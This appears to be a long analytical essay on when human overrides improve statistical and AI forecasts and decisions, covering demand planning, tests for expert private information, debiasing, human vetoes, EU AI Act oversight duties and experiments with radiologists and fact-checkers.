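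People may be able to improve on even a model that includes promotions. Trapero, Pedregal and colleagues (2013), in *Analysis of judgmental adjustments in the presence of promotions*, found that experts' adjustments could improve a baseline forecast during promotions, but not consistently. A statistical model that had learned from past promotions made smaller errors overall, but adding the experts' judgment to that model still improved the forecasts. The adjustments therefore contained information that neither the baseline nor the better model had, along with errors that made them unreliable on their own.

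The company records also support this more favourable view of human skill, because large adjustments went in the right direction much more often than small ones.

### How far students can stand in for planners

Students took part in most of the promotion research and in the replication of Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen's experiment. Fildes and colleagues argue that this matters little, because their students had at least as much statistical training as many working forecasters and earlier research had found few differences between students and professionals on similar tasks.

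They also ran a smaller experiment with 30 executives on an MBA course. Some saw an earlier promotion but no statements, and others saw statements but no earlier promotion. Both kinds of information drew their forecasts away from the 50% average. Their median increase was 39.8%, higher than the students' 30% but still too low. Their mean increase was 49.4%, almost exactly right, but only because overestimates offset underestimates.

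The executives' results suggest that business experience doesn't remove the tendency to be distracted, but the products were invented, so the executives had no experience selling them and couldn't ask a supermarket's buyer how much shelf space a promotion would get. Knowledge of the products probably does help. Fildes and colleagues cite research by Franses in which more experienced forecasters at a pharmaceutical company made more accurate adjustments.

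People in the promotion experiments underestimated the effect of promotions, whereas planners in companies tend to raise forecasts too far. Their motives also differed, since the students had no marketing colleagues to please and no sales targets. Fildes and colleagues tried to make some of the students optimistic by offering them a chance to win a shopping voucher if a promotion raised sales by more than 50%, but this had no significant effect. The voucher was a poor substitute for pressure from a manager who wants a high forecast. The experiments are therefore better evidence that people misjudge the size of an effect than that planners will underestimate it.

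Experienced planners may also handle variable sales differently from laboratory participants. O'Connor and colleagues' participants did especially badly when a series was highly variable. But Sanders and Ritzman's warehouse planners, who knew their products well and forecast only a day ahead, did better than the statistical forecast on highly variable series. Armstrong and Collopy report that, for those series, using the planners' judgment alone worked better than combining it with the statistical forecast.

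The two findings are compatible if sales varied for different reasons in the two settings. In the laboratory, a computer generated the variation at random, so nobody could have predicted it. In the warehouse, some of the variation presumably came from large customers' orders, which someone who had spoken to the customers could have predicted even though they look random in a sales history.

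## Methods for testing and correcting overrides

To improve overrides, a company has to find out whether its planners have information the model lacks, and then use that information without adding the noise in their judgments. Comparing the planners' average error with the model's won't show whether they have such information, because a planner can have decisive facts about some cases and still forecast worse than the model overall.

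### Testing for knowledge the model lacks

In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) devised a test for whether an expert uses information the model lacks. It uses pairs of cases with the same model inputs. If the expert correctly tells the cases apart more often than chance would explain, the expert must be using other information. The test works even if the expert is less accurate than the model.

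Suppose a model forecasts sales of 100 umbrellas in each of two shops with the same sales history, prices and weather. A planner adds 40 in the first shop and leaves the second alone, and customers buy 130 and 95. The planner's errors are 10 and 5 units, or 15 in total. Swapping the two adjustments would give forecasts of 100 and 140, with errors of 30 and 45, or 75 in total. One pair could be luck, so the test uses many:

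1. Choose pairs of past cases whose model inputs are identical or nearly so.
2. For each pair, toss a coin, and swap the expert's two judgments if it lands heads.
3. Add up the errors of the shuffled judgments.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often the shuffled judgments beat the real ones.

If the expert knows nothing beyond the model's inputs, the real judgments are equally likely to rank anywhere among the shuffled ones. If only 5 of 1,000 shuffles beat them, the result is unlikely to be luck.

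Alur and his co-authors applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. Doctors can assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine facts, such as blood pressure and haemoglobin. The doctors admitted 86% of the patients, but only about 42% went on to need urgent treatment, die within 30 days or return after being sent home. The doctors' decisions were right for 55% of patients and caught 99% of the serious cases. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right for 60% of patients and caught 98% of the serious cases.

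The doctors still passed the test easily. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the doctors' decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in 2. It would have made no difference in the other pairs, because the doctors had treated both patients alike or both had the same outcome. The doctors therefore admitted the right patient in 42 of the 44 pairs where a swap would have mattered, and coin tosses would do that well less than once in a billion attempts.

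The test doesn't show what the doctors knew. They may have asked about blood thinners, which make bleeding worse and which the score leaves out. If so, the hospital could add blood thinners to the score, and the doctors might then have less to contribute.

The outcome is also a problem because only admitted patients could receive urgent treatment in hospital, which could make admission look like a good prediction. Alur and colleagues reply that a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decided on the treatment, and that they counted discharged patients who later came back. This reduces the problem but may not remove it.

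### Using expert judgment only in some groups

Matching pairs become scarce as a model uses more inputs. Even with only nine inputs, 2,893 of the bleeding patients in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) fell into 669 groups with identical values, most containing just a handful of people.

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) therefore use larger groups in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*. The analyst picks a class of models that the organisation could realistically use. A group is indistinguishable if no model in that class can predict much of the difference in outcomes within it. Formally, for every model *f* in the class, the covariance between its prediction *f*(*X*) and the outcome *Y* within the group has an absolute value of at most a small number *α*.

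Within each group, the analyst then fits a line that predicts the outcome from the expert's judgment *Ŷ*. If the line is flat, the expert's judgment has no effect on the prediction. With outcomes and judgments on a scale from 0 to 1, the mean squared error in the group is lower than that of any model in the class by at least

4 Cov(*Y*, *Ŷ*)² − 2*α*

If the covariance is 0.1 and *α* is 0.005, the gain is at least 0.03.

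They tried this on 500 chest X-rays that three radiologists and eight algorithms had checked for a collapsed lung. Overall, the radiologists and the algorithms did about equally well. But on 148 of the X-rays, or 29.6%, every algorithm diagnosed a collapse, while the radiologists recognised some of the patients who didn't have one. The published rates imply these counts:

| | Collapses found (of 106) | Other patients recognised (of 42) | Correct (of 148) |
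|---|---|---|---|
| Each algorithm | 106 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 107 |

Letting a radiologist overrule the algorithms on these X-rays would have added at most one correct diagnosis, and letting the second radiologist do so would have lost nine. The radiologists' judgments were still informative. When the first radiologist diagnosed a collapse, 79% of the patients had one, compared with 49% when the same radiologist ruled it out. A hospital should therefore use this radiologist's opinion to adjust the estimated probability of a collapse rather than to replace the algorithm's answer.

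The radiologists saw only the X-ray, so they had no extra facts and must have read the same image differently. The answer counted as correct was the majority opinion of five other radiologists, which may favour people with the same training.

The 2024 triage study sorted the bleeding patients into seven groups that simple decision trees could not divide any further. The doctors' decisions still helped predict outcomes within these groups. But on 724 patients held back for testing, adding the doctors' decisions reduced the mean squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that was not statistically significant. Experts can therefore have extra information and still add little to average accuracy.

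A hospital could instead choose for each group whether to admit everyone, discharge everyone or follow the doctor. One policy followed the doctor in a single group and automated 86% of decisions. It admitted 53.6% of the patients who turned out not to need admission, while the doctors admitted 77.0%. But it caught only 97.4% of serious cases, compared with the doctors' 99.7%, and guidelines call for at least 99%. Alur and colleagues compared the 2,187 possible policies on the same 724 patients, so the ones that did best would probably do slightly worse on new patients.

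### When the expert's action changes the outcome

The test is harder to interpret when experts do more than predict. In *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues applied it to academic advisers at Georgia State University, who worked with an early-warning system for struggling students. The advisers logged which of 20 kinds of action they took at each of 3,507 meetings with 424 students. The researchers paired students with similar records and swapped the advisers' actions between them, to see whether the real actions were more closely related than the swapped ones to students' later grades or next-term enrollment.

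Five kinds of action passed, making up 5,615 of the 8,385 actions, or about two-thirds. An action can pass because it reflects expertise or because it affects students without any special knowledge behind it, so this result doesn't show that two-thirds of the actions reflected expertise. Schechtman and colleagues prove that data of this kind can't separate the two explanations without further assumptions.

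Three of the five actions, including advice to correct a course schedule, were associated with lower grades. Either the advice did harm, or the advisers gave it to students they could see were in trouble. Another action, recommending a schedule, was associated with enrolling the next term, but students who plan to return are more likely to ask for a schedule.

The advisers' notes are better evidence of private information. One student had a medical condition that made it hard to walk far, so the adviser planned a timetable with classrooms close together.

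The test probably gives the advisers too much credit, though. It matched students on facts from when they enrolled, such as their high-school grades, and on the current term. An adviser who reacted only to last term's grades could pass, even though software can easily use those grades.

The test can also miss expertise in rare actions, because few pairs contain one student who received the action and one who didn't. This limitation is serious when testing the broken-leg defence, which is about rare overrides.

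### Averaging and removing bias

The simplest correction is to average the model's forecast and the manager's. In *Database Models and Managerial Intuition* (1990), Blattberg and Hoch combined the two in five business settings. Combining them raised R², the share of variation that the forecasts explain, by an average of 0.09, or 16%, over the better one alone. Blattberg and Hoch also assessed a rule of weighting the two equally.

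Averaging works because errors in opposite directions cancel. If the model's errors have standard deviation *s*, the manager's have standard deviation *t*, and the correlation between them is *r*, the average has an error variance of

(*s*² + *t*² + 2*rst*) / 4

Suppose *s* is 20 units and *t* is 30. If the errors are uncorrelated, the average has a standard deviation of 18, so averaging in even a clearly worse forecaster's predictions improves on the model. If the correlation is 0.5, the standard deviation is 21.8, and the company should use the model alone. The correlation is likely to be higher if managers see the model's forecast before making their own.

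When a planner adjusts the system forecast, averaging the system and final forecasts halves the adjustment. This is more accurate than either ignoring the adjustment or applying it in full if the multiplier *k* is between 0.25 and 0.75. Halving would probably have improved the manufacturers' increases, which had a weight of about 0.45, but it would have discarded useful information from their cuts, which had a weight of 0.99.

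In statistical debiasing, the analyst uses past errors to fit an equation that predicts the error of the final forecast, then adds the predicted error to each new forecast. In a pooled study of about 147,000 forecasts, Fildes and colleagues found that a debiasing procedure improved the adjusted forecasts.

The records of the four supply-chain companies show how much the benefit could vary. In their 2006 working paper, Fildes and colleagues predicted each error from the size of the final forecast, measuring both in standard deviations of the product's sales. For increases in one of the retailer's product groups, the equation was

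actual sales − final forecast = 0.325 − 0.399 × final forecast

If a product's sales have a standard deviation of 50 units, a final forecast of 200 units equals 4 standard deviations. The equation predicts an error of −1.27 standard deviations, so the corrected forecast is about 136 units. If the pharmaceutical company's planners had lowered a product's forecast to 200 units, and its sales had the same standard deviation, the correction would add only 4 units.

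The next table gives the share of variation in the errors that these equations explained.

| Company | After increases | After cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmaceuticals | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Food | 6.7% | 2.4% |
| Household products | 16.5% | 9.0% |
| Retailer, first product group | 29.6% | 10.0% |
| Retailer, second product group | 44.9% | 9.0% |

Debiasing could have helped the retailer a great deal and the pharmaceutical company hardly at all. The equations would explain less of the error in new forecasts, because the researchers fitted them to these data after removing extreme cases. The retailer's planners had also added units to avoid running out of stock, so if the retailer removed those units from its forecasts, it would have to add a suitable margin when ordering.

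### Asking only for what the model lacks

A planner who makes a complete forecast has to interpret the sales history, the season and the price, all of which the model may handle better. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021), in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, propose instead asking the planner how much the algorithm should change its forecast to account for information that only the planner has. The algorithm then uses the answer as an input and can learn how much weight to give it.

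The narrower question leaves out the random errors people make when they interpret public information. Suppose the effect of private information has a standard deviation of 10 units, so it adds 100 to the variance of the model's errors. The planner judges that effect with a random error of 5 units and interprets the public data with a random error of 15 units.

If the company asks only about private information, the answer contains a signal with variance 100 and noise with variance 25. At best, using it removes 80% of the variance due to the private information. If the company asks for a complete forecast, the algorithm can subtract the predictable part, but the noise variance rises to 250 (25 + 225). Using that forecast removes at best only 29%.

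Ibrahim, Kim and Tong prove that the narrower question produces more accurate predictions when people make random errors. Experiments with students and online workers supported this. The advantage disappears for perfectly consistent forecasters, because an algorithm can work out how they use public data and subtract the effect. The advantage also shrinks when people are erratic in judging the private information. If that random error were 20 units instead of 5, asking the narrower question would remove 20% of the variance, and asking for the complete forecast would remove 14%.

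Planners can answer the question properly only if they know which variables the model uses. For the same reason, telling people this reduced errors in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*.

### Letting software or a supervisor correct the planner

A company can also let planners adjust forecasts as usual and correct the result afterwards. Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen tested this method, which they call integrative judgment learning, in *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* (2023). The software checks a person's adjustments for bias and corrects the forecast accordingly. *A Planner-centric Approach to Judgmental Forecasting* (Van Hove, 2024) reports that the method was more accurate in the laboratory, and in most cases in the field, than ordinary adjustment and other ways of combining people and models.

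This approach doesn't require planners to recognise their own biases or answer a new kind of question, but it can only correct patterns that recur. If a planner has raised forecasts too far 200 times, the software can learn to reduce the next increase, but it has no similar cases to learn from when the planner first adjusts for a factory fire.

At many companies, a manager already checks and approves the planner's changes. In the first experiment in Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Lee's *Guiding supervisors in artificial intelligence-enabled forecasting* (2025), supervisors who saw only how likely adjustments in general were to improve the AI's forecast were too optimistic about planners' adjustments. Their choices also showed mean anchoring, a pull towards an average.

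If a supervisor knows only that 50% of adjustments improve the forecast, that overall probability is little help in choosing which ones to approve. If 75% of large cuts improve the forecast but only 35% of small increases do, the supervisor can approve the cuts and reject the increases.

In the second experiment, supervisors received this kind of guidance, based on the direction and size of the adjustment. Making the probabilities differ more did not significantly change how much supervisors used the guidance when the level of detail stayed the same. When the probabilities differed more, supervisors used the guidance more if it was more detailed. But if a company already knows these probabilities, software can apply them without a supervisor. A supervisor is useful only for checking what the software can't, for example by phoning the customer whose order the planner mentioned.

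### Simple rules for planners

Companies can also try to prevent bad overrides with rules, though there is less evidence for these. A popular rule is to require a reason for every change. Van Hove, who works for a software company, recommends that planners choose a reason code so they can later see which kinds of reason led to good adjustments, but he reports no test of this.

Recording the reason for each override would at least fill a gap in the evidence. In an earlier version of the pooled study, Fildes and colleagues noted that none of the data sets documented why planners had made their adjustments. If planners had recorded "customer confirmed order" for some changes and "feels strong" for others, researchers could have compared the two groups directly. A menu of codes may not be enough, because a planner in a hurry can pick "promotion" every time. A short note that names a source, such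 as a customer's email, is easier to check.

When researchers tested a ban on small changes on the four companies' records, it did badly because it also blocked many good small cuts. A rule that blocked only small increases would avoid that problem, but a company should test it on its own past forecasts before using it.

Van Hove also describes a measure from the food company Kraft Heinz, the percentage of forecasts that nobody changed. A target for this percentage discourages needless changes, but it could also discourage a planner from adjusting a forecast for a strike. He also suggests showing a warning when software estimates that a change is unlikely to help. Such warnings may not work, since participants in Lim and O'Connor's 1995 experiment kept making harmful adjustments even though, as Fildes and colleagues recount, a display showed that these were reducing accuracy and costing them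 money.

Meehl proposed keeping a record of each clinician's overrides, and all the statistical corrections depend on records of this kind. Collecting enough cases is difficult, because a company needs about 190 overrides to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a planner who is right 60% of the time from one who is guessing.

### Could a correction spoil the best overrides?

The most serious objection to automatic correction is that it may shrink the rare adjustment that is exactly right. Suppose a planner makes 100 adjustments. One correctly lowers a forecast by 700 units because of a strike. The other 99 change forecasts that were already exact by 50 units each. If the same multiplier is applied to every adjustment, the value that minimises the total squared error is 0.66, which cuts the correct adjustment by about a third.

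| What the company applies | Error on the strike product | Error on each other product | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustments | 700 | 0 | 490,000 |
| All adjustments in full | 0 | 50 | 247,500 |
| 66% of every adjustment | 235 | 33 | About 164,000 |
| Only the strike adjustment | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The single multiplier is the best of the first three options, but it still leaves the strike forecast 235 units too high. Like naive advice weighting, it wrongly gives a verified fact and a hunch the same weight.

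A company can exempt adjustments that meet Meehl's four conditions and correct the rest. Planners will then be tempted to claim exemptions for weaker cases, so someone has to check the supporting facts and record the results of exempt adjustments separately. Different multipliers for increases and cuts would also help, since the manufacturers' cuts to forecasts needed almost no shrinking.

Corrections also depend on the future resembling the past. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover relationships in the data that change over time. If a pandemic begins, a correction based on three quiet years may shrink large cuts just when they are right. The company should suspend the correction when errors suddenly grow, and estimate it again once it has new data.

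Planners may also inflate their adjustments once they know about the correction. If the software halves every change, a planner who wants to add 40 units can enter 80. This response to the incentive is plausible, but it is not a measured effect. If everyone doubled every adjustment, the software would eventually reduce adjustments to a quarter instead of half, and the forecasts would be the same as before. Forecasts would be worse until then, or if some planners inflated more than others or changed how much they inflated. Scoring planners on the number they entered, before any correction, would give them a reason to enter what they believe.

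### Accuracy or money

Doherty (2024) argues in *A Critical Evaluation of the Assumptions of Forecast Value Added* that continuously scoring every human step is wasteful, though he accepts that a one-off analysis can show overconfident planners how much harm they do. Doherty works for Lokad, which sells supply-chain software, and argues that forecasts should be automated.

Doherty argues that forecast value added can't separate insight from luck. If a marketing manager raises the forecast for apples because of a new slogan, and sales rise, the slogan may have had nothing to do with it. This is true of a single adjustment, but a long record can show whether someone's adjustments help more often than luck would explain. Doherty discusses Gilliland's example of a committee whose forecast was worse than the alternative in 11 of 13 weeks. If each week were an independent coin toss, a result at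 least that bad would occur only about 1% of the time. The company can stop using the committee's forecasts without knowing why they are worse.

He also points out that the 50 best methods in the M5 forecasting competition, which used Walmart's sales data, all relied on machine learning, and that the winner was a student with little forecasting experience. This is good evidence for investing in better models but weaker evidence against overrides, because the competition compared forecasting methods on historical data and didn't test whether a planner who had just spoken to a customer could improve the forecasts.

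Doherty also warns that departments may make needless changes to look useful. They would do this if the company counted their contributions. But needless changes make forecasts worse on average, so over a long period they should lower a department's score. A sales team with a score to protect may be more likely to withhold uncertain but valuable news.

Doherty's strongest argument is that an adjustment can make a forecast more accurate and still lose money, as the car-parts and pricing experiments showed. Gilliland partly agrees, and asks whether an improvement of one percentage point is worth an analyst's salary. Doherty replies that this question still treats accuracy as the thing to pay for, when a company should measure the expected gains and losses from its decisions.

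He is right about the goal, but a company can keep scoring people by measuring the money their overrides gain or lose instead of their accuracy. It can run the system forecast and the final forecast through the same ordering rule and compare what each order would have cost in missed sales and unsold stock. It has to estimate the sales it missed, but accuracy scores also require that estimate if the shelves were empty. If enough money is at stake, the company can choose at random which overrides take effect, as the car-parts retailers did. Accuracy still helps explain why an override lost money, because a planner who misjudged demand needs a different correction from one who predicted it well but ordered too much.

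## Human vetoes over AI outputs

A demand planner who distrusts a forecast can replace it with another number, but many people who supervise AI systems can only block an output. For example, a benefits officer may be able to stop an AI system from cutting off someone's payments, or an engineer may be able to stop an AI agent from deleting a file, without having to propose an alternative.

A reviewer with a veto doesn't have to choose the size of a change, a task the manufacturers' planners did badly when they raised forecasts. But the reviewer still has to tell exceptions from ordinary cases, and can't hedge with a small adjustment. The car-parts buyers' vetoes of product removals lowered profit on average, so there is no reason to assume vetoes are safer than other overrides.

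### Three purposes of a veto

Organisations give people vetoes to correct errors, to keep a person answerable for decisions, and to stop rare, severe harm.

A human veto corrects errors if it makes decisions more accurate. The forecasting evidence suggests that reviewers will improve on a good system only if they have information the system lacks and seldom veto its outputs for any other reason.

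Answerability is a separate reason for a human veto. A tenant who loses her housing benefit may want to explain her situation to someone who can give her reasons and reverse the decision. An agency could reasonably accept slightly less accurate decisions in return for this. Accuracy records can show how much accuracy the agency gives up, but not whether the exchange is worthwhile.

Average accuracy is also a poor measure of vetoes meant to prevent severe harm. An operator who can shut down the software controlling a chemical plant may have no good reason to do so for ten years, and then prevent an explosion by doing it. Anyone who judged the veto before then would see only a few needless shutdowns and could conclude that it was worthless.

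### The duty in European law

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education and public benefits. Providers, the companies that develop these systems or put them on the market, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the wording of the requirement as of 27 July 2026.

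The people who oversee a system must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an AI system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output
- halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

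A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

These duties do not apply yet. Under an amending EU law, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas of use such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as medical devices, that already fall under certain EU safety laws. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Commission can limit the oversight duty for products whose own safety laws protect people at least as well.

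Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to override a system, but it does not require anyone to measure whether their overrides help. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that by focusing on providers, the Act does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. For example, a provider can warn hospital staff about the bias, but the hospital decides whether they have ten minutes or thirty seconds for each case.

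### Green's case against relying on vetoes

Criticism of such laws predates the current wording of Article 14. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of official guidance and ten documents about two controversial kinds of risk assessment, in criminal justice and child welfare. The drafters assumed that people could catch an algorithm's mistakes but rarely cited evidence for this. Green concludes that most research contradicts this assumption and that people cannot reliably do what the policies require.

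Green's second objection is that human oversight makes faulty tools look acceptable. Suppose an agency buys software that wrongly flags many families for investigation, and a caseworker has to approve 60 flags a day. The agency can reassure the public that a person makes every final decision. When an investigation harms an innocent family, the veto that was meant to ensure accountability lets the agency and the software company blame the caseworker, who had neither the time nor the information to stop it.

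Green proposes that before a government agency uses an algorithm, it justify in writing why the algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public must then be able to review the justification, and the agency may use the algorithm only after democratic approval. Green does not conclude that governments should abandon algorithms or let them decide alone. His proposal resembles the advice from Dawes and his co-authors to use human judgment to improve a model instead of overruling it case by case. Examining 5,000 past decisions together can reveal a bias that no caseworker would notice in a single file.

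But this kind of review can't do everything a veto does. Green himself gives reasons for leaving officials some discretion: policies have conflicting goals, and a fixed rule can't adapt to a situation nobody foresaw. An official may also have private information. A model may also be used outside the conditions it was built for, as when a hospital applies a risk score to patients much younger than those in the original data. A doctor may notice this long before the next formal review. If the whole model is unsuitable, though, the hospital should stop using it.

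Field studies have found both good and bad uses of discretion. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, summarise several of them:

- De-Arteaga and colleagues found that child-welfare hotline workers were less likely to follow a risk score when the software displayed an incorrect one, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval.
- Cheng and colleagues found that workers using a screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, narrowed the gap between the shares of Black and white children selected for investigation to 9%, from 20% for the algorithm alone.
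- Albright found that Kentucky judges overrode a recommended bail default in favour of harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.
- Sele and Chugunova found that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations.

The hotline study comes closest to the broken-leg defence, because the workers resisted scores that were wrong. It counts against any claim that people can never catch an algorithm's errors. But Sele and Chugunova got the opposite result, so an agency can't assume that its own staff will resemble the hotline workers, and it needs the evidence that Green asks for.

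### Radiologists with an AI system's advice

In medicine, a doctor usually has the final say over an AI system's advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works with 227 radiologists, who diagnosed past patients from chest X-rays. The researchers varied whether the radiologists also saw an AI system's estimated probabilities of disease, and whether they saw the patient's clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results). The AI system had only the X-ray.

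A diagnosis counted as correct if it agreed with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. By this standard, the AI system was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Showing the radiologists its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average, but showing them patients' clinical histories did, which means they were able to use information that the system lacked.

People can add something useful without having a decisive fact. For example, a cloudy patch on an X-ray may be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough makes pneumonia more likely, and without a cough the doctor has more reason to suspect cancer. The cough is private information but not a broken leg, because it only changes the probabilities.

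Confident predictions from the AI system improved radiologists' diagnoses, while uncertain ones made them worse. The predictions also helped radiologists who were unsure but made confident radiologists less accurate. Agarwal and his co-authors trace this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the predictions too little weight relative to their own opinions, and they treated the two as independent although both were based partly on the same image.

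Suppose a disease has a 50% probability before anyone sees the X-ray. A radiologist sees a shadow and raises the probability to 80%, and the AI system also estimates 80% because of the same shadow. The correct probability is still 80%. If the two estimates were independent, each would multiply the odds by 4, giving odds of 16 to 1 and a probability of 94%. A radiologist who underweights the AI system won't go that high, but any increase above 80% is a mistake.

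In a theoretical model by Amin and colleagues, the harm from such double counting depends on how much information the person and the AI system share. When they share little, the system's advice helps even people who ignore the overlap. With more overlap, a weak system's advice makes people's decisions worse, and only a stronger system's advice improves them. When they share nearly everything, the choice is between the person alone and the system alone. In each case, automation eventually becomes the best option as the system improves, unless people also learn to use its advice better.

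For the radiologists, too, the best arrangement was usually to divide the cases. Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should diagnose each patient, given the AI system's prediction and the cost of a radiologist's time. Most cases were best left either to the AI system alone or to a radiologist who had not seen its prediction. Dividing cases also avoids naive advice weighting, because nobody has to combine two opinions.

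### Automating only the confident cases

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, updated August 2026) tested a division of this kind. Members of the American public judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false. They could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. The AI system was GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiment began in 2024, and it had no internet access.

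In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements after seeing the AI system's probability that the statement was true. They were right 73.5% of the time, about as often as the AI system alone, but on different statements. When the AI system put the probability at 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it put the probability below 33% or above 69%, people would have done better to accept its answer.

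The researchers used these results to design several arrangements and tested them on new participants, with eight statements per person under each:

| Who decides | Do people see the AI system's probability? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide every case | No | 68.9% |
| People decide every case | Yes | 72.3% |
| AI system decides every case | Does not apply | 73.3% |
| AI system decides confident cases, people the rest | No | 74.7% |
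| AI system decides confident cases, people the rest | Yes | 74.9% |

Having people decide the uncertain cases raised performance by 1.6 percentage points over full automation. Having them decide the confident cases as well lowered performance by 2.6 points. Showing them the AI system's probability on the uncertain cases made almost no difference.

People overruled the confident answers too often mainly because they were overconfident. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Correcting their overconfidence would have raised accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points, compared with 0.1 for correcting their neglect of the AI system's probability. The radiologists, in contrast, distrusted the AI system more than they overrated themselves. Demand planners reacted more strongly to poor forecasts from AI than from traditional models, so a reviewer who has recently seen an AI system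 fail may be especially prone to the radiologists' mistake.

Participants also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI system was certain than when it was most uncertain. This is sensible for ordinary statements but risky if a reviewer's job is to find the rare confident answer that is badly wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues then estimated the effect of switching to GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026, with web search. By itself, Sol judged 86.4% of the statements correctly. The best arrangement would still leave 13.9% of cases to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but the gain in accuracy over full automation would shrink from 2.3 percentage points to about 0.4. If people made every final decision after seeing Sol's probability, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These estimates assume that people would respond to Sol's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's. Sol's true accuracy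 may be higher, because 12 of 20 sampled apparent errors came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database.

The experiment is strong evidence against a general human veto as a way to correct errors. Participants could look up information that GPT-4o couldn't, yet accuracy still fell on the answers it was confident about. However, the participants were not experts, and the experiment counted every mistake equally. It also did not test a narrower veto, in which an organisation could automate confident cases but let a reviewer block one based on a documented fact.

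An agency could stay answerable by having a person make every final decision, but this would lower accuracy by 2.6 points with GPT-4o and an estimated 3.7 with Sol, compared with the best division of cases. It might keep much of the same answerability with a smaller loss of accuracy by automating the cases where the model is confident and giving anyone who objects a prompt hearing with an official who can reverse the decision.

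### Admissions officers who saw different scores

Another worry about human oversight is that reviewers will follow whatever score a model gives them. Lee and colleagues tested this during the 2022 admissions cycle at a selective American university. They built two models that predicted applicants' chances of admission with similar accuracy and scored each applicant from 1 to 10. Both models used the same kinds of information, but one was trained on one year of applicants and the other on two.

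For each of 19,545 applications, admissions officers saw a score from one of two models, chosen at random. The models gave different scores to 14,305 applicants, or 73.2%. Among these, the university admitted about 4.4% when officers saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points was not statistically significant, and larger gaps between the scores did not have consistently larger effects.

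The officers evidently did not just copy the scores. The 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points, which rules out a large effect in absolute terms. But the effect could still matter to applicants, because so few got in that an increase of 1.1 points would raise their chances by about a quarter.

The experiment also doesn't show that the officers were good at correcting the models. Their decisions didn't depend on which score they saw, but they may have ignored the scores, given them little weight, or relied on them while overlooking small differences. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. Good oversight requires people to resist a wrong score and accept a right one, but there is no agreed right answer about whom a university should admit.

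The setting probably made it easier for the officers to judge independently of the score. They were experienced, read essays and recommendation letters that the models lacked or used differently, and treated the score as a rough guide to which files needed attention. No applicant was admitted or rejected automatically because of a score. A clerk who has to explain every departure from a recommendation might behave differently.

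### Blocked actions leave no result

A reviewer who blocks a loan never learns whether the borrower would have repaid it. Economists call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. Demand planners don't have this problem, because they find out what customers bought whether or not they changed the forecast.

Suppose an AI system approves 1,000 loans and a reviewer vetoes 50 of them:

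| | Would have repaid | Would have defaulted | Does the lender find out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetoed | 45 | 5 | No |
| Allowed | 931 | 19 | Yes |

The lender sees the 19 defaults that the reviewer failed to prevent, including who defaulted and how much money was involved, but not the 45 customers whom the reviewer turned away needlessly. More vetoes therefore seem to be the answer, even though nine in ten were already wrong. The mistakes that the lender can't see are false alarms, which matter most when exceptions are rare.

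If the AI system refuses loans and the reviewer can block a refusal, different outcomes are hidden. A lender that grants the loan after a veto learns whether the veto was a mistake, but not which of the remaining refusals a better reviewer would have blocked. An organisation therefore has to work out which outcomes are missing from a reviewer's record before relying on it.

The lender could learn some of the missing outcomes by granting a random tenth of the vetoed loans, much as the car-parts retailer ignored its buyers' vetoes in about 15% of stores. If the reviewer vetoed 500 loans a year, the lender would learn 50 outcomes. If 45 of those borrowers repaid, it could be fairly confident that between 79% and 96% of all the vetoes were needless.

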